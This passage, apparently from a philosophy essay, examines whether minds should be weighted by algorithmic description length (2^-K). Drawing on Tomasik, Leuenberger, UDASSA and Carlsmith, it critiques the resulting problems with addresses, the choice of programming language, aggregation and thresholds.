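The Global Priorities Institute's question about equally intense pains is also a moral one, about whether the less conscious pain would be less bad. The arguments for high implementation depend on a similar possibility, that an experience could matter less because the machine implements it to a lower degree, rather than because the mind is less alert. The institute also asks how to weigh the number of subjects against the number of experiences when several subjects share one experience. A partly insulated computer could raise the same question. If its two halves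 counted as two subjects sharing a single experience, a builder would have to decide whether the second subject had any value without a second experience.

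## What description length does to those arguments

The arguments for high implementation imply that a builder should raise the degree to which a good mind is implemented, but not how much a given rise is worth. We can use *K* to calculate this if we multiply the value of every mind by 2^−*K*, much as Tomasik's formula does. Each extra bit then halves a mind's value, and a builder can compare two machines by subtracting one description length from the other.

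### Which minds pay for extra bits

A mind that takes 100 more bits to describe than another must have 2^100, or about 10^30, times as much value to count equally. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of typed text. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived, so if human minds needed the extra 100 bits, one life of the simpler kind would outweigh all of them together by a factor of 10^19. No ordinary theory of wellbeing could make up the difference, because a mind's value would have to double with every extra bit in its description.

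Whether richer minds need the extra bits depends on what K measures. The example mind's program is 10,000 bits long, and a richer mind's program is 10,100 bits long. Both run on laptops, and both can be read with the same 200-bit voltage rule.

| What K measures | Simpler mind (bits) | Richer mind (bits) | Richer mind's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mapping alone | 200 | 200 | Unchanged |
| The mind's program and the mapping | 10,200 | 10,300 | Divided by 10^30 |
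| A universe, an address in it and the mapping | 2,540 | 2,540 | Unchanged |
| The mapping minus the mind's program | −9,800 | −9,900 | Multiplied by 10^30 |

Only the prior in Tomasik's Bayesian approach penalises a mind for richness itself, because it adds the length of the program to the length of the mapping. His original formula uses the mapping alone, so a genius and a dullard running on identical laptops can count equally.

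Measuring K from nothing, as UDASSA does, also avoids penalising the richer mind, because the laws of physics produce the laptop along with whatever program is on it. Like Finney, Leuenberger (2014) argues in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* that generating the universe and finding a person in it takes far fewer bits than describing a random human-like brain state, which might take a petabyte.

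The last row uses Millhouse's discount for complex machines as an exponent, though he did not propose it as a measure of value. This reverses the problem by making the richer mind count for 10^30 times as much as the simpler one, so a builder would have to sacrifice any number of ordinary people for somebody whose program is a line longer.

Under the mapping version, the minds most at risk are those that run in complicated software. In a later essay, *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) imagines a scientist who scans a poor philosopher's brain and simulates the philosopher in a copy of the room. Neither version can tell which one it is. The scientist pays the original a large reward for leaving by the red door, but the simulated version is tortured to death if it leaves that way. If they choose the blue door instead, the original gets nothing and the simulated version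 ends painlessly.

Leuenberger compares the shortest programs that would find each version's experience. In a brain, the movement of electric charge is close to the neural activity that matters. In a supercomputer, the program must also translate binary currents into the shapes and voltages of simulated cells. If that takes just 20 more bits, the philosopher is about a million times more likely to be the original. Leuenberger expects a much bigger gap because simulation software is so complex, and the philosopher therefore takes the red door.

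He thinks the same number measures how much consciousness each version has, so an ordinary digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain it copies. If he is right, you could make copies of yourself and set them to tedious work without worrying about how they felt.

But the simulator's complexity seems to be the wrong thing to count, because a mapping has to find the neural activity in memory, not contain the software that calculates it. If the simulator keeps each cell's voltage in an orderly table, a few hundred bits might be enough. Reading a real brain could take more, since the mapping has to recognise neurons in irregular tissue. Leuenberger admits that accurate figures can't be obtained yet, and without them it isn't clear whether the brain or the simulation has the shorter description. He allows that a mind on neuromorphic hardware or a quantum computer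 could be more conscious than a biological brain.

### When atoms outweigh people

The highest weights go to computations so simple that almost anything implements them. An automaton that changes state once at noon had a 50-bit mapping, so its weight was 2^150 (about 10^45) times that of a mind that needs the voltage rule.

Tomasik suggested that such computations may have too little value for their weights to matter. His essay *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics* gives some idea of how small that value would have to be. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and Earth has about 10^10 people. If each atom has at least 10^−70 of a person's sentience, the atoms together match or exceed humanity. That comparison gives every atom and every person the same weight. If we also weight the atoms by their short mappings, the threshold falls by a factor of 10^45, so an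 atom's computation would have to be worth less than 10^−115 of a person for people to matter more.

Setting the value to exactly zero is the easy way to get below that limit. Many functionalists can do this, because they think experience requires a minimum of structure that a two-state automaton lacks. Tomasik can't, because he thinks every physical system has some trace of mind. He compares a hand that withdraws from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other. At the most abstract level, both follow the rule "if this condition holds, withdraw", and he sees no natural place to draw a line between them.

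He also argues that people who do draw one should still give some tiny probability to being wrong, and that the quantities involved can overwhelm almost any probability. By his generous estimate, intelligent computation will be possible for at most 10^200 years, while empty space may go on fluctuating for something like 10^(10^(10^56)) years. He notes a 2014 proposal by Sean Carroll and colleagues that undisturbed empty space would not fluctuate at all, which would weaken this part of the case. The reasoning is also suspect because it would work equally well for countless other strange hypotheses with any probability above zero, including some that imply we should do the opposite.

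Tomasik's other response was to accept that simple computations dominate, a view he says he came to embrace after some initial scepticism. This gives a builder very little guidance, because the dominant term in the sum has no known sign. Nobody knows whether an electron that moves away from another is suffering, avoiding suffering or neither. Tomasik himself isn't sure that attractive and repulsive forces differ morally.

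A better defence is that a builder needs to compare only what a choice can change. Two laptops with the same number of atoms contain about the same amount of trivial computation, which cancels when we subtract one total from the other. Leuenberger says something similar about the lifeless patterns his theory includes. He expects them to have insignificant value, and an agent can ignore any pattern its actions don't affect.

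This works well when K includes the universe and the address. Suppose an experience is simple enough for a 1,000-bit program to print directly. Nearly all of its weight then comes from that program, which contains no universe and which nobody in our universe can alter. People can alter only the part of the weight that comes from real animals or machines, and this part is no larger than it would be for a richer experience with an equally short address and mapping.

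The cancellation is much less secure when K measures the mapping alone. A chip that runs one degree hotter has more atomic collisions per second. If each collision counts as a computation with 10^45 times the weight of a mind, even a tiny difference in heat could matter more than whether the mind on the chip is happy. Tomasik asks whether changing a system's temperature would change how much sentience it contains, but doesn't claim to know.

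In practice he limits the influence of the sum by treating his moral concerns like parties in a parliament. He suggests a rough budget for them: 10% of his resources for the clear suffering of higher animals, 25% for insects and similar creatures, 40% for digital minds in the far future and 25% for the most speculative possibilities, including physics. This keeps neutrinos and gluons from getting everything, but it means the 2^−*K* weights no longer determine how much anything matters, since they would give atoms nearly the whole budget.

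### Concern that depends on an address

When K includes an address, two people with identical lives can differ in value because one is easier to find. Carlsmith's numbered rooms illustrate this. He used them to argue against UDASSA as a theory of what to expect, but some of its defenders answer that the weights express how much they care about each person. Carlsmith says this would be a strange form of discrimination, since all the people in the rooms are equally real, and so is their pain. He imagines giving the person in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the person in room 100, and apologising by citing the room number.

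With his own code, the person in room 1 has 729 times the weight of the person in room 100, so an arm in room 100 still outweighs a lollipop in room 1 if the arm is worth more than 729 lollipops. For room 1,000,000, the ratio is over a billion, and the lollipop probably outweighs the arm.

Real addresses would lead to equally odd advice. Picking out a brain-sized region of the visible universe takes about 280 bits. Suppose a very distinctive star takes 200 bits to describe, and a place near it takes 40 more. Anyone who lives there can be located with 40 fewer bits, and so counts as much as about a trillion people elsewhere. A builder should therefore put happy minds close to landmarks and unhappy ones as far from them as possible, and it might be worth making landmarks where there are none.

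Leuenberger's first paper contains another kind of unequal concern, based on similarity. He finds that somebody in mind-state *a* should value the wellbeing of mind-state *b* with a weight proportional, within constant factors, to 2^−*K*(*b*|*a*), where *K*(*b*|*a*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *b* from *a*. The more two mind-states have in common, the more weight somebody in one should give to the other. You would therefore care more about a person who thinks as you do than about a stranger with unfamiliar memories, and the stranger would have the opposite priorities. Many people behave in a similar way, but most moral theories hold that they should correct for it.

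Defenders reply that description length extends the practice of counting copies, which everyone accepts. In a finite world, twice as many people in pain is twice as bad. In an infinite world, there may be infinitely many people of every kind, so counting no longer distinguishes them. Suppose that one kind of mind occupies one region in 1,000 and another kind one in 2,000, and that both patterns continue forever. If we choose an address by tossing coins, we will hit the more common kind about twice as often. The weights therefore give that kind about twice the total, and they keep the total finite even though there are infinitely many minds of each kind.

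This is a good reason to want some unequal weights if we insist on a total for an infinite world, but it doesn't explain why the weights of neighbours in a row of ten rooms should differ by a factor of 27. Two other methods would also avoid equating the two kinds of mind, without favouring people whose locations are easier to describe. We could measure how densely people of each kind occur within larger and larger regions, though the answer may depend on how the regions grow, and sometimes the density never converges. Or we could compare actions instead of worlds. If a builder's choice affects a million people, we can add up the effects on those million and ignore everyone else. Only choices that affect infinitely many people would then need special weights.

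### Advice that changes with the language

Changing the programming language could alter the length of a mapping by perhaps a few hundred bits. That didn't matter earlier, when the gap between a computer and a wall was 9,800 bits, but once K is an exponent, a change of a few bits can matter a great deal. Suppose a builder can afford either machine A, which would run a life worth 1 unit, or machine B, which would run a life worth 50.

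| Language | Mapping for A | Mapping for B | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 bits | 210 bits | A, by a factor of about 20 |
| Second | 215 bits | 205 bits | B, by a factor of about 51,000 |

Neither language has to be rigged, because ordinary languages often differ by 15 bits. If any two reasonable languages can differ by up to 300 bits in either direction, the gap between two mappings can shift by 600 bits. The weights are then a reliable guide only when one machine's weight is more than 10^180 times the other's. The difference between a computer and a wall is large enough, but two well-made computers almost certainly differ by far less, and those are the machines a builder has to choose between.

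The same problem affects the case of the philosopher at the red door. A gap of 20 bits made the original a million times more likely than the simulation, but another language could reverse those odds. Leuenberger relies on the true gap being much larger, and on using a very simple universal computer as the standard. But Dai argues in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007) that no one universal computer is clearly the right choice, and this objection applies to Leuenberger's standard too.

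Tomasik can accept some of this, since he thinks how much to care about a system is partly up to us. But people usually expect moral disagreements to be about a substantive question, such as whether pain matters more than pleasure. Two builders could agree completely about the lives on offer and still disagree by a factor of a million about what the purchase is worth, because one measures mappings in LISP and the other in Java. A manufacturer could also advertise its machines using whichever language gave them the shortest mappings.

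Averaging over several languages would make the advice less erratic, but it still wouldn't be neutral, because somebody has to choose which languages to include. An average of 2^−*K* also depends mostly on whichever language gives a machine its shortest mapping, so adding one language that gives it a shorter mapping could change the result.

### One system or two?

In Tomasik's formula, the weights of all the mappings for a system add up to 1. The system's value is therefore a weighted average over those mappings, and averages don't combine the way totals do.

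Suppose two identical machines each run a mind worth 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that for each machine on its own, the mappings that find the mind have a combined weight of 0.9 and the rest find something worthless. Counted separately, the machines are worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Now somebody puts both in one box and calls it a single system. A mapping can read the left machine, the right machine or both:

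| Reading of the box | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mind on the left | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The mind on the right | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both minds | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Something worthless | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The box is worth 1.2, although nothing inside either machine has changed. Different weights would change this figure, but it would match the original 1.8 only if nearly all the weight went to reading both machines at once. The loss could be much greater for larger systems. A city of a million people would be worth about as much as one person if most short mappings of the city pick out a single inhabitant.

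Even if we used 2^−*K* without requiring the weights to add up to 1, the single-machine readings of a thousand machines would add up to no more than those of one. A mapping that reads one machine in a box of *N* needs about log₂ *N* bits to specify which machine, and those bits divide its weight by *N*. UDASSA avoids the question of how to divide the world because it treats everything as a single system, but the problem returns as uncertainty about whether the shortest program picks an atom, follows a computer or chooses from a list of computers.

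Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, finds a similar difficulty in any ethics that adds up the welfare of individuals. His main example is Ned Block's thought experiment in which the people of China use telephones to simulate a brain. The citizens remain conscious, so if the whole country is conscious too, there are minds inside a mind. Leaving out one citizen whose calls hardly matter gives another system that works almost as well. There are over a billion such systems, and it would be odd to count each one as a further mind.

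Tomasik considers several ways to decide what to count, and none works well for the two machines. Counting only the smallest systems leaves single transistors or particles, which contain no mind like ours. Counting only the largest leaves the whole universe, with everybody in it sharing one unit of weight. Counting every possible collection of matter would include the left machine, the right machine and the pair, which comes to 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 3.0. It would also include the left machine together with any selection of the objects around it. Ten pens on the desk would give 1,024 such collections, all containing the same mind.

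A more promising idea is to start with a template for each kind of experience and look for the smallest pieces of matter that match it. This would ignore the pens and find one mind in each machine. However, it requires a list of templates before counting starts, and Tomasik worries that a short list would miss some experiences that matter. A template could also fit either half of a double-thick computer, so the number of minds would again depend on whether the halves count separately.

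For now Tomasik falls back on common sense to pick out the most obvious individuals at each obvious level. This works for two laptops on a desk but is much less helpful for a cluster of processors that interleaves a hundred conversations, where one could reasonably count the processors, the conversations or the whole cluster.

### Thresholds and gentler penalties

A threshold removes most of these problems. Suppose a system counts fully if its mapping is less than half as long as the mind's program, and otherwise doesn't count at all. A mind on a good computer then still counts fully if it is 100 bits harder to read, and its address doesn't matter. The wall still doesn't count, and neither does the noon automaton, because its program might take 10 bits and its mapping takes 50. A change of language affects only systems near the threshold.

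A threshold reduces the claim that valuable minds should be highly implemented to the advice that they should be implemented properly, which any engineer would already give. It also doesn't determine how many systems there are. If a box of two machines counts as one system that passes, we still have to decide whether it contains one mind or two.

We could keep a scale but make it less steep only if we had some other way to exclude contrived mappings, because the steepness of 2^−*K* keeps the sum of the weights finite. Suppose we halved a mind's weight with every two bits instead of every one. There are roughly 2^10,000 mappings that take 10,000 bits, and each would have a weight of 2^−5,000, so together they would have a weight of about 2^5,000. The 200-bit voltage rule would have a weight of 2^−100. Even if only one long mapping in 2^1,000 yielded a mind, the contrived mappings of a single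 wall would outweigh the laptop's mind by a factor of about 2^4,100.

A scale that reaches zero provides one. For example, the earlier grade is based on the fraction of the program's length that a mapping saves. The laptop with a 200-bit mapping scores 0.98, and one with a 300-bit mapping scores 0.97. The extra hundred bits now lower the grade by one percentage point instead of by a factor of 10^30. Switching languages might change this small mind's grade by three points. If the program were a billion bits long, the same switch would hardly change the grade.

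This scale seems the most sensible, but it weakens the case for using a scale at all. Almond used 2^−*K* because it gives the share of all programs that would find a mind, and the fraction saved doesn't correspond to any such share. The fraction also gives builders very little to aim for, because a realistic mind would have such a long program that nearly every working computer would score above 0.999. A slightly happier life would then be worth more than any further improvement in the grade.

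### Using K only to choose between readings

A more modest proposal is to use K to decide which computation a given system performs, then value the resulting mind in full. Millhouse designed his criterion for roughly this job. We never compare mapping lengths across systems, so nobody counts for less because their mind is complicated or their address is long. If we simply chose the shortest mapping, we would still choose the noon automaton over every mind, so we have to compare only readings of the same abstract machine, or discount for complexity as Millhouse does.

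By design, this doesn't determine which of two machines implements a mind more fully, so it can't give a builder a reason to pay extra for a higher degree of implementation.

Letting one reading win outright also makes small differences decisive. The behaviour of Tomasik's learning machine favoured one reading of its rewards. If the evidence were weaker, two readings might differ by a single bit, with the machine suffering on the shorter one and content on the other. A weighted sum would treat this as a nearly even mixture. If the shorter reading won outright, the machine would count as suffering, and a change of description language could make it count as content instead.

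### Beliefs instead of values

The remaining proposal uses 2^−*K* to guide belief, not to weigh value. In one version, the weight is the probability that a system is conscious. Leuenberger considers this reading of his own number and rejects it because it allows someone to sincerely believe they are conscious and be wrong. He prefers to call the number a quantity of consciousness.

Whether the weight is a quantity or a probability makes no difference to anyone who maximises expected value. Suppose a company runs a million emulations in pain, each with a weight of one millionth. If the weight is a quantity, the company causes as much pain as one ordinary person would feel. If it is a probability, and the emulations are either all conscious or all not, there is a one in a million chance that a million people are in pain. The expected amount of pain is the same, so every odd result about atoms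 and addresses would carry over. Only someone especially averse to enormous disasters would treat the two cases differently.

A version that does change the advice uses the weights only to work out which mind you are likely to be. In the example of the philosopher with the two doors, the simulation is functionally equivalent to the original, so any reasoning that persuades one to take the red door will persuade the other. Both take it, and the original gets the money while the simulation dies under torture, however confident each was of being the original.

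Leuenberger stipulates that the torture would not be worth the money. A philosopher who cares equally about both versions should therefore take the blue door, even at odds of a million to one. Taking the red door makes sense only for someone who cares just about themselves, or who thinks the simulation's agony counts for less. In Dai's argument about the ten-sided die, the probability also seemed reasonable but the decision went against it.

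Separating belief from value in this way restores equal concern, so a mind with little measure matters as much as any other. This removes the builder's reason to prefer a higher degree. Any minds in the wall also count again, unless a threshold or similar test excludes minds that can be found only with a codebook.
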